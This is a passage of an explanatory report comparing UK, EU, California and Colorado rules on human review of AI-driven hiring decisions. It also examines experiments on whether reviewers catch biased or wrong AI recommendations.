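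The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, lists criteria for meaningful human involvement in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). Reviewers have to apply the criteria to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The ICO published this guidance as a draft for consultation on 31 March 2026 (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year and a statutory code after that (*AI and recruitment*). The criteria could therefore change, but Article 22A is already in force.

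California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027 and apply only to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy act. The National Law Review explains that they cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They therefore don't apply to an employer whose recruiter is sufficiently involved in the decision. Otherwise, the employer must give notice and let people opt out, though it may limit the opt-out.

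Colorado's law takes effect on the same day but has a lower threshold. *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) covers software whose output "materially influences" an employment decision, even if a person makes the decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different". Colorado doesn't require anyone to review a rejection in advance, but a rejected applicant can request human review afterwards, which the employer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

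The EU AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the employer using it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a person to approve each rejection. The EU has postponed these duties for recruitment systems until 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

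California also has a stricter law, the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), which requires a person to check individual decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the National Law Review. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire an employee. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision.

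SB 947's corroboration duty does not apply to hiring, so the recruiter in the example could ignore it. Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026) described the original bill as covering decisions about "current employees". When the legislature passed the bill, the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, its author, again described it as a law about firing and discipline. The duty would apply to an employer that used an AI interviewer to question an employee about alleged misconduct.

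An earlier version of the California act required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, according to an analysis written for the Legislature. The signed act allows the reviewer to corroborate a decision with the same data that the system used, according to the National Law Review's summary. A reviewer could therefore miss an error. If the software misheard an employee's answer, for example, its conclusion would still match its own transcript.

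### What the reviewer must know, see and be able to change

The table compares the four sets of rules that can apply to hiring. The UK row combines Article 22A with the ICO's draft criteria.

| Rules | Competence | Information | Time | Authority | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Understands the system's limits and the risk of automation bias | Enough to interpret the output correctly | No minimum | Can disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system | System logs, for at least six months |
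| UK GDPR | Has training in the system's logic, limits and risks | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | Before the decision takes effect, with no minimum | Can alter the decision | How the person was involved |
| California privacy regulations | Knows how to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information | No minimum | Can make or change the decision | Not part of the test |
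| Colorado SB 26-189 | Has training to conduct the review | Primary evidence, plus the system's purpose, limits, inputs and main factors | No minimum | Can approve, modify or override the decision | Records that show compliance, for three years |

All four require the reviewer to have authority to change the result, which corresponds to what Sterz and colleagues call causal power. None sets a minimum time per case or a daily limit on cases. An employer could train its recruiter well, give her full authority, and still leave her only two minutes per applicant. She might fail the information test because she couldn't look at enough evidence, but a regulator would have to show that from the circumstances.

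Only the EU and Colorado deal explicitly with deference to the machine. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Colorado goes further by requiring that the reviewer "does not default to the system output". But whether a reviewer has defaulted is hard to prove or disprove in a single case. If a recruiter agrees with the AI about 38 out of 40 applicants, she may be deferring to it, or it may be right about those 38.

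In August 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) proposed much more detailed requirements. Where feasible, the reviewer would be someone who neither made the original decision nor reported to the person who did. Management could not steer her or retaliate against her. She could not use automated decision-making technology to help with the review, and the employer would have to complete it within 45 days. The employer would also have to keep a record of her training, the evidence available to her, the times of the review and her written reasons.

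One provision of that draft treated a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that the review was meaningful. But a careless reviewer can also reverse a correct decision, so an employer could cite mistaken reversals as evidence that its reviews were meaningful.

The department changed the August text's reviewer standards in October, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026), and adopted a final version on 19 November. Under the adopted rules, a company that refuses a review as commercially unreasonable must give specific evidence for that claim, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

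### The 460 applicants whom nobody reviewed

Under UK law, these rejections are solely automated because no person took part in them. The ICO's draft gives online recruitment without meaningful human involvement as an example of a decision with a significant effect, and Edwin Coe calls candidate-ranking tools a textbook example of automated decision-making.

The ICO counts the AI interviewer's evaluation of each applicant as a decision, even if a recruiter set the cutoff at 40 in advance. It treats the decision as a person's own when software only applies a simple rule that the person fixed, such as which payment cards a business takes. If the recruiter checked a sample of 20 rejections before they went out, the other 440 would still be solely automated. The employer therefore has to offer those applicants the safeguards or pay someone to review all 440 rejections.

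UK law allows solely automated decisions based even partly on health information or other sensitive data only under narrow conditions, such as the person's explicit consent. In a live interview, an applicant explaining a gap in her work history may mention an illness without being asked about her health. If the software takes that answer into account, the employer may have broken this stricter rule without knowing it.

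California's privacy regulations also clearly cover the 460 rejections, provided that the employer is a covered business.

In Colorado, the ranking plainly affected the outcome, since it kept 460 people away from the recruiter. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft gives a similar example, in which software picks 10 of 87 applicants for interviews and the employer must notify the other 77. That software uses information from a consumer reporting agency, not an interview, but the Act also covers interview scores that materially influence a decision. Each of the 460 should have had notice of the software beforehand, and should get an explanation within 30 days and a chance to request review.

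If one in ten of them asks, the employer must review 46 cases, which would take about 11 and a half hours if someone played every recording. This is far less work than reviewing everyone, but it helps only applicants who suspect a mistake and challenge it. An applicant whose "fifteen calls an hour" was transcribed as "fifty" might spot the error if she requested her data, and she could have it corrected. She could not demand that the score be corrected, because the Colorado General Assembly excluded scores, opinions and predictions from that right.

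Her reviewer would have to consider "relevant, available primary evidence", a term the Act doesn't define. The recording is the obvious candidate. An employer that had deleted it might argue that the transcript was the only evidence available, even though the transcription software could have introduced the error. The Act requires employers to keep records that show compliance, but it doesn't list interview recordings among its examples.

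Employers could also dispute how much review is commercially reasonable. The August draft presumed that review was reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. Losing a chance at one job is probably not that severe. But paying someone to listen to a 15-minute recording costs little, so an employer would struggle to show that it couldn't afford to.

Colorado applicants may have to wait before these requirements matter in practice. The AI company xAI has challenged the Act in federal court, and the attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). Until 2030 he must also give companies 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, and the Act gives applicants no new right to sue, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making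 Technology* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce asked for more time, at least twelve months after the final rules are published, in Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026).

The EU AI Act is the least definite about what a human reviewer must do. From December 2027, an employer that left the 460 rejections unreviewed could still argue that trained people oversee the system by monitoring its results in bulk. Article 22 of the EU's older GDPR separately restricts solely automated decisions, so the AI Act alone would not settle whether the rejections were lawful.

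### The 40 applicants whose summaries the recruiter read

The recruiter has a better argument here because she looks at each case before the decision takes effect and can reject anyone on the list. If she also has training, the main dispute is whether a summary gives her enough information.

The ICO's draft requires a reviewer to take into account "the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based", but doesn't mention summaries or recordings. In one of its examples, an HR manager reviews data from a clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness, and the ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. The employer could cite this example in defence of its recruiter, but the manager sees the data behind the warning, while the recruiter reads a summary, which is another program's account of the interview. Her involvement looks weak if she never checks the summary against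 anything, and would look stronger if she opened the recording whenever a summary seemed odd or an applicant was a borderline case.

California's test is harder for the reviewer to meet, because she must analyse both the software's output and any other relevant information. If she reads only AI-written summaries, she has probably analysed only the output. Reading each applicant's CV as well would give the employer a plausible defence, though she couldn't tell from the CV that the software had misheard an answer.

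The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) considered two standards for this problem. The first depends on whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the software's output. The second depends on whether she analysed independent information and whether the output played a much smaller role. According to Byte Back (2026), a law firm blog, employers could more easily use the second standard to place their tools outside the Act. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* (2026) warned that the choice of standard would decide whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools.

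According to the National Law Review, the October draft used a standard closer to California's and included a presumption of influence that employers could rebut. An employer might rebut it if the recruiter had listened to the interviews and graded them herself, but would have little evidence of independent judgment if she had read only summaries.

A vendor might try to avoid the problem by removing the scores, because Colorado's Act excludes tools that people use solely to summarise information for human review. However, the Colorado Department of Law proposed in August to treat any opinion or characterisation in the software's output as an inference, which could count as influence. A statement that a candidate has worked night shifts for two years would be a summary, but a comment that she seemed hesitant about night shifts might not be.

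These thresholds give employers a reason to have recruiters listen to interviews, since careful review can take a decision outside some of the rules, but also a reason to exaggerate what recruiters do. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Under Colorado's October draft, whoever makes the decision keeps its legal duties even if a third party runs the software, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). An employer therefore can't avoid those duties by blaming the vendor for poor summaries.

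### Whether reviewers can do what the laws assume

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people are often unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies can create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty algorithms. A private employer could likewise use its recruiter to avoid responsibility. It could truthfully tell a regulator that a trained person with full authority had approved every invitation, even if she had copied the AI's ranking, as reviewers have done in some hiring experiments.

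Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier make a narrower criticism in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), questioning whether the EU should require awareness of automation bias instead of regulating the risk directly. A recruiter may know that people defer to machines and still defer to one at the end of a long day. They also argue that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a provider can add a warning to the screen, but the employer decides how many summaries the recruiter reads. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

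Defenders of these laws can reply that the laws require much more than a person's presence. Article 14 covers the system's design, including its interface, and Article 26 adds training, authority and support. Colorado prohibits defaulting to the system's output, and its August draft would have protected reviewers from management pressure. An experiment in which tired or powerless reviewers perform badly does not show that reviewers with better working conditions would also perform badly.

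This reply has some force, because several of the duties address known reasons why oversight fails. Authority is the easiest to check, since an employer can show that its recruiter can reverse a score. Information is harder to check. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank on software for screening written applications, found that a vendor building on another company's language model may lack the technical information it needs to show compliance. The employer then has trouble overseeing the system, and training its recruiter better won't supply the missing information. Punzi and colleagues offer a checklist that turns the Act's duties into questions for developers, but they leave empirical evaluation of it to future work.

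The larger weakness is that an employer can meet the tests in the table by documenting its reviewers' training, authority and access to recordings, without measuring their catch rate. Green proposes that agencies should have to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Planting errors could provide that evidence. If the employer in the example put invented jobs into ten of 40 fictional summaries and the recruiter approved them all without opening a recording, the employer would know that reading summaries was not an adequate check.

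## Experiments on whether reviewers correct biased hiring recommendations

To test whether reviewers correct biased hiring recommendations, researchers have given participants AI recommendations with a known bias and measured whom they chose. In the three experiments below, participants read CVs, short biographies or tables of personal details, and nobody held an interview.

### Recommendations that favoured one race

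Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the US to shortlist fictional candidates for 16 occupations. Half were high-paying, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, and half were low-paying, such as housekeeper and usher. The participants came from Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and were not selected for recruiting experience. About 39% said they had a little experience hiring or managing employees.

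In each round, a participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. All five candidates were men. Two were White and two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), which the CVs indicated through names and memberships of student and ethnic associations. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, 40 other people rated them, and the researchers kept the four closest in quality for each job. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him.

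Anyone who picks three of the four qualified candidates has to take two from one group and one from the other, so someone with no racial preference would choose a White majority about half the time.

Participants made their first shortlist without AI. In the next three rounds, a simulated AI marked each candidate with a green tick or a red cross. In the neutral round, it recommended one qualified candidate from each group. In the severely biased round, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For the moderately biased round, Wilson and colleagues measured how often three real language models favoured each group when ranking similar CVs, and used the same rates. For example, these models favoured White over Black candidates about 84% of the time for the well-paid jobs. Other participants saw the same degree of bias in the opposite direction.

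The table shows how often the AI and the participants favoured White candidates. The participants' figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| AI's recommendations | AI, well-paid jobs | Participants, well-paid jobs | AI, low-paid jobs | Participants, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
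| Moderately favour non-White candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely favour White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severely favour non-White candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Wilson and colleagues found that people favoured the AI's preferred group "up to 90% of the time". That figure is for well-paid jobs under severe bias, and it holds whichever group the AI preferred. The University of Washington, where most of the team works, gives "around 90%" for severe bias in general, which is slightly too high for the low-paid jobs.

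The 90% figure also overstates how many people copied the AI, because about half of the shortlists would have leaned toward the AI's preference by chance. If each participant either copied the AI or chose as they would have without it, about 81% must have copied it for the well-paid jobs and between 67% and 74% for the low-paid ones.

Under moderate bias, the researchers could not detect a difference between the participants' rates and the AI's. The estimates are imprecise, so people may not have copied the AI exactly. For the same reason, people without AI may not have chosen both groups equally, as the finding suggests. For low-paid jobs, they favoured White candidates 41% of the time without AI and 54% with neutral recommendations, but the researchers could not distinguish this gap from chance.

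Wilson and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of the AI. In some conditions, people who rated its recommendations as poor still followed them. For example, when the AI severely favoured non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than they were without AI.

Other participants said the recommendations were not important to their decisions. Their choices changed by only 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, with White candidates recommended for well-paid jobs and non-White candidates for low-paid ones. When the bias was reversed, their choices changed by 49.3%. Perhaps people resist a bias more easily when they recognise it. But this analysis was exploratory, and participants gave their opinions of the AI after the task, so those opinions may have depended on which recommendations they saw.

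The experiment can't establish that all of this was automation bias. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so a participant who used a green tick to break a tie wasn't ignoring evidence in the CVs that the AI was wrong. The AI's fault was a pattern across many shortlists, and each participant saw only one severely biased set of recommendations. A recruiter who used such a system for months might notice that it kept rejecting Black applicants. Moderate bias would be harder to notice, because the system would still recommend some Black applicants.

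The participants had two of the things that the laws require of a reviewer, because they could choose any candidate and could see the CVs as well as the AI's output. But they had little time and no training in the system's limits. The researchers told them only that the study was about how closely AI matches human decisions and whether it saves time, so they had little reason to look for bias. Wilson and colleagues think that better training could help, partly because participants who did a bias exercise before screening made less stereotypical choices.

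### Professionals who often ignored the AI

People who hire for a living might be harder to sway with biased recommendations. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment described in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). About half worked in HR and made hiring choices, while the bankers decided whom to lend to.

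The applicants were members of the public who did an artificial job, adding up sets of four numbers for five minutes. HR professionals then each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to "hire". They earned more if the people they hired had solved more sums, and applicants received a wage only if someone hired them. The HR professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and "interview score". This score came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence, so the experiment tested decisions based on written profiles, not interviews.

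The researchers trained two versions of an AI to predict who would do well. The generic version used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair version left both out. One group of professionals used the generic version, another used the fair version, and a third had no AI. The researchers told users which version they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Few recruiters are likely to get such a blunt warning from a vendor.

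The professionals followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, close to what they would have done by tossing a coin. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. In their conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment.

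Many of these overrides led to worse hires. HR professionals with the generic AI hired people who had solved 59.9 sums on average, but the average would have been 64.8 if they had always followed its recommendations. With the fair AI, the average was also 59.9, and always following it would have raised this to 61.2. These gaps might be smaller with new applicants. The researchers did not test the AI on a separate group of people, and they acknowledge that they may therefore have overestimated its performance.

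The generic AI still affected who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. Those who used the fair AI no longer favoured women. According to the report's summary, those who used the generic AI were biased against women, but the detailed results describe only a weaker preference for women. The generic AI therefore seems to have moved choices towards men, by an uncertain amount. It also reduced Italians' chances of being chosen. The fair AI did not remove German professionals' preference for German applicants.

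An AI can shift the overall result even if people often disagree with it. The 477 professionals who used the generic AI made 5,724 choices in total, and a small influence on each choice is enough to change the average. A recruiter could therefore truthfully say that she often overrides the AI while her firm's hiring becomes more biased.

A reviewer's own account of how she uses the AI may be unreliable. Gaudeul and colleagues found no relation between how much professionals said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it. People who used the generic AI rated it no less fair than others rated the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that the generic AI took gender and nationality into account. An employer that asks its reviewers whether they think independently should compare their answers with what they did.

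Gaudeul and colleagues also checked whether a fair AI could make a prejudiced person discriminate more effectively. Professionals with stronger preferences for one gender or nationality chose accordingly, but these preferences affected their choices about equally with or without AI. In principle, a fair AI could still have this effect. For example, a recruiter might hire a man unless the woman is better by at least two points. If the woman would score seven at the job and the man six, a recruiter with a perfectly accurate AI would see that the gap is only one point and hire the man. Without AI, she might misjudge them as eight and five, and hire the woman by mistake.

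### What the professionals said about their employers

After the experiment, the researchers interviewed 13 participants who volunteered. These professionals saw their role as representing their employer's view and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. According to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's own article on the study, professionals often put company interests ahead of fairness.

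A reviewer who notices a bias may still not correct it. Suppose an AI keeps marking down applicants who can't work late, and the recruiter realises that most of them are mothers. If her manager has asked for people with "full flexibility", she may treat the pattern as company policy and leave the scores alone. She would then lack what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, which a better interface would not give her.

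The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. They were most willing to use AI to analyse data and least willing to let it draw out "soft" information about applicants. They doubted that it could rate an interview. Only 13 people volunteered, so the interviews can suggest why some professionals go along with a biased AI but can't be used to estimate how many do.

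### Why the two groups behaved so differently

Wilson and colleagues' participants mostly copied the AI, while the European professionals followed it only slightly more often than chance. Experience is one possible reason for the difference, but the experiments also differed in several other ways.

Wilson and colleagues deliberately made their candidates equal, so people had little besides the AI's ticks and crosses on which to base a choice. The European applicants differed in age, education, income and other visible ways. The professionals had also just stated which characteristics they preferred and seen a table of their answers, so they had their own criteria before they saw any recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar pre-commitment, but the professionals committed to general preferences, not to a judgment of each applicant. The professionals had also heard how the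 AI worked, including its bias.

Nobody varied these features one at a time, so we can't tell from the experiments which ones mattered. In both experiments, a biased AI shifted people's choices toward its bias, and human review did not reliably remove that bias. The results don't establish that professionals are immune to automation bias, or that ordinary people approve whatever an AI recommends.

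### How the type of model changed what people accepted

Neither experiment measures the true rate at which reviewers catch biased recommendations. The candidates in Wilson and colleagues' experiment were equally qualified, so no single recommendation was wrong. Hybrid Hiring, an older experiment reported in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022), used a task with right answers. However, its participants were US workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, not recruiters, and the researchers collected the data in 2019, before employers had today's language models.

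Each participant read eight real biographies without names or job titles and picked the four people who belonged to a given occupation. For example, four might be surgeons and the other four physicians, with equal numbers of men and women in both sets. Some participants worked alone. Others saw recommendations from one of three systems: a neural network, a simpler "bag-of-words" model based on which words appear, not their order, and a program that chose at random. The screen looked the same in each case, and participants could override any recommendation.

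The bag-of-words model passed on more of its bias to users than the neural network did. On its own, it identified female surgeons 16 percentage points less often than male ones, and people who used it had the same gap. People working alone had a gap of six points, which was not statistically significant. The neural network had a gap of seven points on its own, but people who used it had a gap of three, which was also not significant. For paralegals, people working alone favoured women by nine points. This rose to 15 with the bag-of-words model and fell to three with the neural network.

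One result doesn't fit this contrast. People who saw random recommendations identified female surgeons 13 points less often than male ones, although the random program had no significant bias and the gap was much smaller among people working alone. Some of the differences between systems may therefore be noise.

Peng and colleagues also counted how often people accepted a wrong recommendation. Depending on the occupation, participants accepted 70–81% of the bag-of-words model's errors and 50–66% of the neural network's. The researchers suggest that people trusted the bag-of-words model more because they could make more sense of its choices, but did not test this explanation. Participants saw no reasons for any recommendation.

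It would be easy to conclude that people reviewed the neural network more carefully. Combining Peng and colleagues' published rates gives a less flattering picture. These are the approximate results for the surgeon task, per 1,000 biographies:

| | Bag-of-words model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI alone | 180 | 110 |
| Catch rate | 19% | 36% |
| False override rate | 14% | 28% |
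| Errors after people decided | 260 | 320 |

People caught more of the neural network's errors, but they also reversed twice as large a share of its correct answers. Their *d′* is only about 0.2 in both columns, so they were hardly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They just rejected more of the neural network's recommendations. This is not true of every occupation, because people recognised its errors better in the task with professors.

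In all six tasks, people who used either trained model were more accurate than people working alone but less accurate than the model alone. The comparison with the model alone is the relevant one for human review. Review made the results in these tasks less accurate overall, even where it reduced a gender gap. A firm may decide to accept lower accuracy in exchange for a smaller gap, but it should be aware of that trade-off when it does.

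These calculations don't apply directly to hiring, because Peng and colleagues knew each person's real occupation, whereas an employer rarely knows who would have been the best hire. Crowdworkers may also be worse at telling surgeons from physicians than recruiters are at judging candidates for jobs they know well.

### From written applications to interviews

None of these experiments planted an error in an interview transcript, summary or score. They are relevant to AI interviewers, but how relevant depends on the kind of error.

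These experiments most closely resemble AI interviewing when the AI interviewer gives one group slightly lower scores. As with the CVs in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, each decision looks reasonable on its own, so recruiters are unlikely to reliably remove the bias just by reviewing interviews one at a time.

The experiments are much less informative about whether recruiters would catch misheard answers. A recording contains clear evidence of that kind of mistake, and Wilson and colleagues' participants had no comparable evidence of bias to find. Their willingness to follow a biased recommendation therefore doesn't imply that a recruiter would ignore an error she could hear. She might catch a much larger share of misheard answers, provided that she plays the parts of the recording that contain them.

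A recruiter may not have time to listen to recordings of AI-conducted interviews. Wilson and colleagues gave participants about one minute for each qualified candidate's CV, to match the pace of real CV screening. At that pace, a recruiter would have four minutes to review four candidates, but listening to four 15-minute recordings would take an hour. She would have to rely on scores and summaries, and would then have less independent evidence than the participants, who could read the CVs.

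An AI interviewer can also affect the evidence that reviewers see. In the experiments, the AI could recommend the wrong person but could not alter anyone's CV or biography. If an AI interviewer skips a follow-up question, the interview gives less evidence about the applicant, who also gets a lower score, and a recruiter who listens to the whole recording may agree with that score. In this respect, the experiments could overstate how effective human review would be after an AI interview.

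The stakes were also low. Wilson and colleagues paid their participants $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work, and no one was actually hired. The HR professionals in the European experiment earned about €6 on average from their choices, and would have earned only about 84 cents more by always following the generic AI. A recruiter who has to answer for a bad hire might check more carefully. But she might also be rushing to fill a vacancy, and a short experiment doesn't reproduce the boredom of a whole day of similar interviews.

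Wilson and colleagues call for studies of experienced recruiters, and of systems that give scores instead of simple recommendations. To test AI interviews directly, researchers could record 40 interviews with actors, then put misheard answers in some transcripts, add invented details to some summaries, and slightly lower the scores of everyone with a certain accent. They would leave the other records correct so that they could also count how often recruiters wrongly override them. Half of the recruiters would get the recordings and half would get only the summaries and scores.

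The researchers would have to measure the accent deduction across all the recruiters' decisions and set a realistic time limit. A recruiter would need 10 hours to listen to all 40 interviews at 15 minutes each. If the researchers paid her for all 10 hours, they would learn little about the decisions she would make for an employer who gives her only two hours.

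## Experiments on helping reviewers catch more errors

Researchers have tried to help reviewers catch errors in hiring by training or warning them, explaining the AI's advice, varying its accuracy, changing the order of the work, and putting a human check between two steps of an automated process. The tests below used written applications or other hiring text, not live interviews.

A higher catch rate doesn't by itself show that such a change worked, because a reviewer can catch more errors simply by overriding the AI more often. Suppose a warning makes the reviewer from the earlier example more suspicious but gives her no new evidence. If she now reverses 8% of the 920 correct assessments instead of 5%, the signal detection formula implies that she catches about 60% of the 80 errors instead of half. She catches about eight more errors but introduces about 28 new ones, so the number of errors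 left after her review rises from 86 to about 106.

### Bias exercises, warnings and responsibility

Employers can cheaply change what reviewers do or read before they start. Wilson and colleagues gave participants an implicit association test, a computer exercise of about five minutes that resembles those used in workplace bias training. Participants pressed keys to sort words and pictures by race and social status, and their reaction times indicated how strongly they associated the two. The researchers randomly assigned participants to take the test before or after shortlisting candidates.

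People who took it first tended to make less stereotypical choices. For well-paid jobs, their preference was 13.0% higher for Black candidates and 12.7% higher for Hispanic candidates. For low-paid jobs, their preference for Asian candidates was 12.6% lower. The overall pattern was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons was, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

It is also unclear whether the exercise helped anyone resist a biased AI. These figures combine choices made with and without recommendations, and Wilson and colleagues reported no significant evidence that the effect depended on what the AI recommended. A recruiter who becomes more willing to choose Black candidates for well-paid jobs will resist an AI that favours White candidates, but she will also more readily follow one that favours Black candidates. Her preferences have changed, but she may be no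 better at noticing bias. The test is appealing partly because it takes only five minutes, but participants who took it first reviewed the CVs immediately afterwards, and the effect might fade by the next day.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) tested written instructions on 93 people, about 90% of them full-time students. Participants used a dashboard with AI ratings to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. The researchers planted three errors in the ratings for each job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and underrated a third because it didn't recognise the academic title "Magister". To find these errors, participants had to leave the overview page and open the applicants' profiles.

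A control group read only an explanation of how the dashboard worked. Another group also read that similar systems had made errors, along with an instruction to check all the relevant information. A third group read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

The warning led people to check more. For the first job, warned participants opened an average of about 15 detailed pages, compared with about eight in the control group. But the warned participants did not choose better applicants. They picked an average of 4.39 suitable people out of five for each job. The control group averaged 4.10 for the first job and 4.46 for the second, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The responsibility notice had no detectable effect on checking or on choices.

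Warned participants may have looked in the wrong place. For the second job, the only material they checked significantly more than the control group did was the transcripts of a chatbot's conversations with the applicants, where they couldn't have found the planted errors. An employer who tells recruiters that "the AI makes mistakes" might get the same result. It might help more to tell them which mistakes to expect and where, for example that the software often transcribes numbers incorrectly.

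The warning may have shown no benefit for other reasons. The control group already made the right choice more than four out of five times, which left little room for improvement, and 93 people are too few to reveal a small effect. The score also can't separate the catch rate from false overrides, because participants lost a point whether they accepted an overrated applicant or rejected a suitable one whom the dashboard had rated correctly.

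Warned participants still rated their own decisions higher, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72 in the control group. If an employer asked recruiters whether the warning had helped, they would probably say it had.

People who opened more profile pages generally chose better applicants, but this may be because conscientious people do both. *The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment by a team that included Kupfer. In it, reminding people of their responsibility or explaining the AI's possible shortcomings did not change the link between how widely they searched and how well they chose.

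Kupfer and colleagues suggest a stronger form of warning, in which the employer plants errors in the system and points them out when a reviewer overlooks them. They base this on research in industrial process control, where people who had experienced a system's failures in training checked it more afterwards. This would take more work than writing a paragraph of instructions, since someone has to create believable errors.

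### Explanations of the AI's advice

An explanation might help a reviewer recognise bad advice if it reveals faulty reasoning. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) tested this as part of five experiments with 1,403 students and HR employees. Each participant read 16 two-page CVs and judged whether each applicant was suitable to be head of quality management at a car company. Half of the applicants met the listed criteria. A control group received no advice, and everyone else saw advice from an earlier screening. The researchers made a quarter of that advice wrong. Since every CV had a right answer, the catch rate and the false override rate can be calculated.

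The first two experiments did not involve explanations. Participants had 45 seconds per CV and were told that the advice came from either an AI or a human colleague. In the experiment with 242 HR employees, those without advice were right about 68% of the time. Those with advice were right 71% of the time when it was correct and 56% of the time when it was wrong. Whether they were told it came from the AI or the colleague made no detectable difference.

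For every 1,000 CVs, the screening would make 250 errors. The HR employees would leave 110 of them uncorrected and add about 215 new ones, for a total of about 325. An employer would have had fewer errors in this task by accepting all of the advice, although a real employer would not know how accurate the advice was.

The other three experiments used students and compared AI advice with and without an explanation. In the first, 328 students had 60 seconds per CV, and some saw a *heatmap*, which coloured the words that mattered most to the AI. Some participants found the heatmaps overwhelming and many complained of time pressure, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 143 students and no time limit.

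The last experiment, with 320 students, replaced the heatmap with simple bar charts. Each bar showed how far the applicant met one criterion, in green if she met it fully and red otherwise. The charts should make some errors easy to spot. If every bar is green and the AI still calls the applicant unsuitable, the advice is probably wrong.

None of the explanations significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. The table shows approximate rates for a typical participant and CV, calculated from Cecil and colleagues' statistical models.

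| Explanation | Catch rate without it | Catch rate with it | False overrides without it | False overrides with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds | 59% | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 67% | 60% | 23% | 20% |
| Bar charts | 64% | 65% | 22% | 20% |

These differences are small and could be due to chance. In the second row, both rates fell, so people who saw the heatmap followed more of the advice, whether it was right or wrong. If that pattern is real, the heatmap made the AI more persuasive without helping people tell good advice from bad. Researchers who measured only false overrides would have mistaken this for an improvement.

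Extra time made little difference either. Averaged over all the advice, students caught 61% of the errors with a 60-second limit and 62% with no limit. These were separate groups of students, so the comparison is only rough.

The bar charts made people more confident in their decisions when the advice was wrong. Cecil and colleagues suggest this may be because the charts made wrong advice easier to detect, but people who saw the charts were not significantly more likely to reject it.

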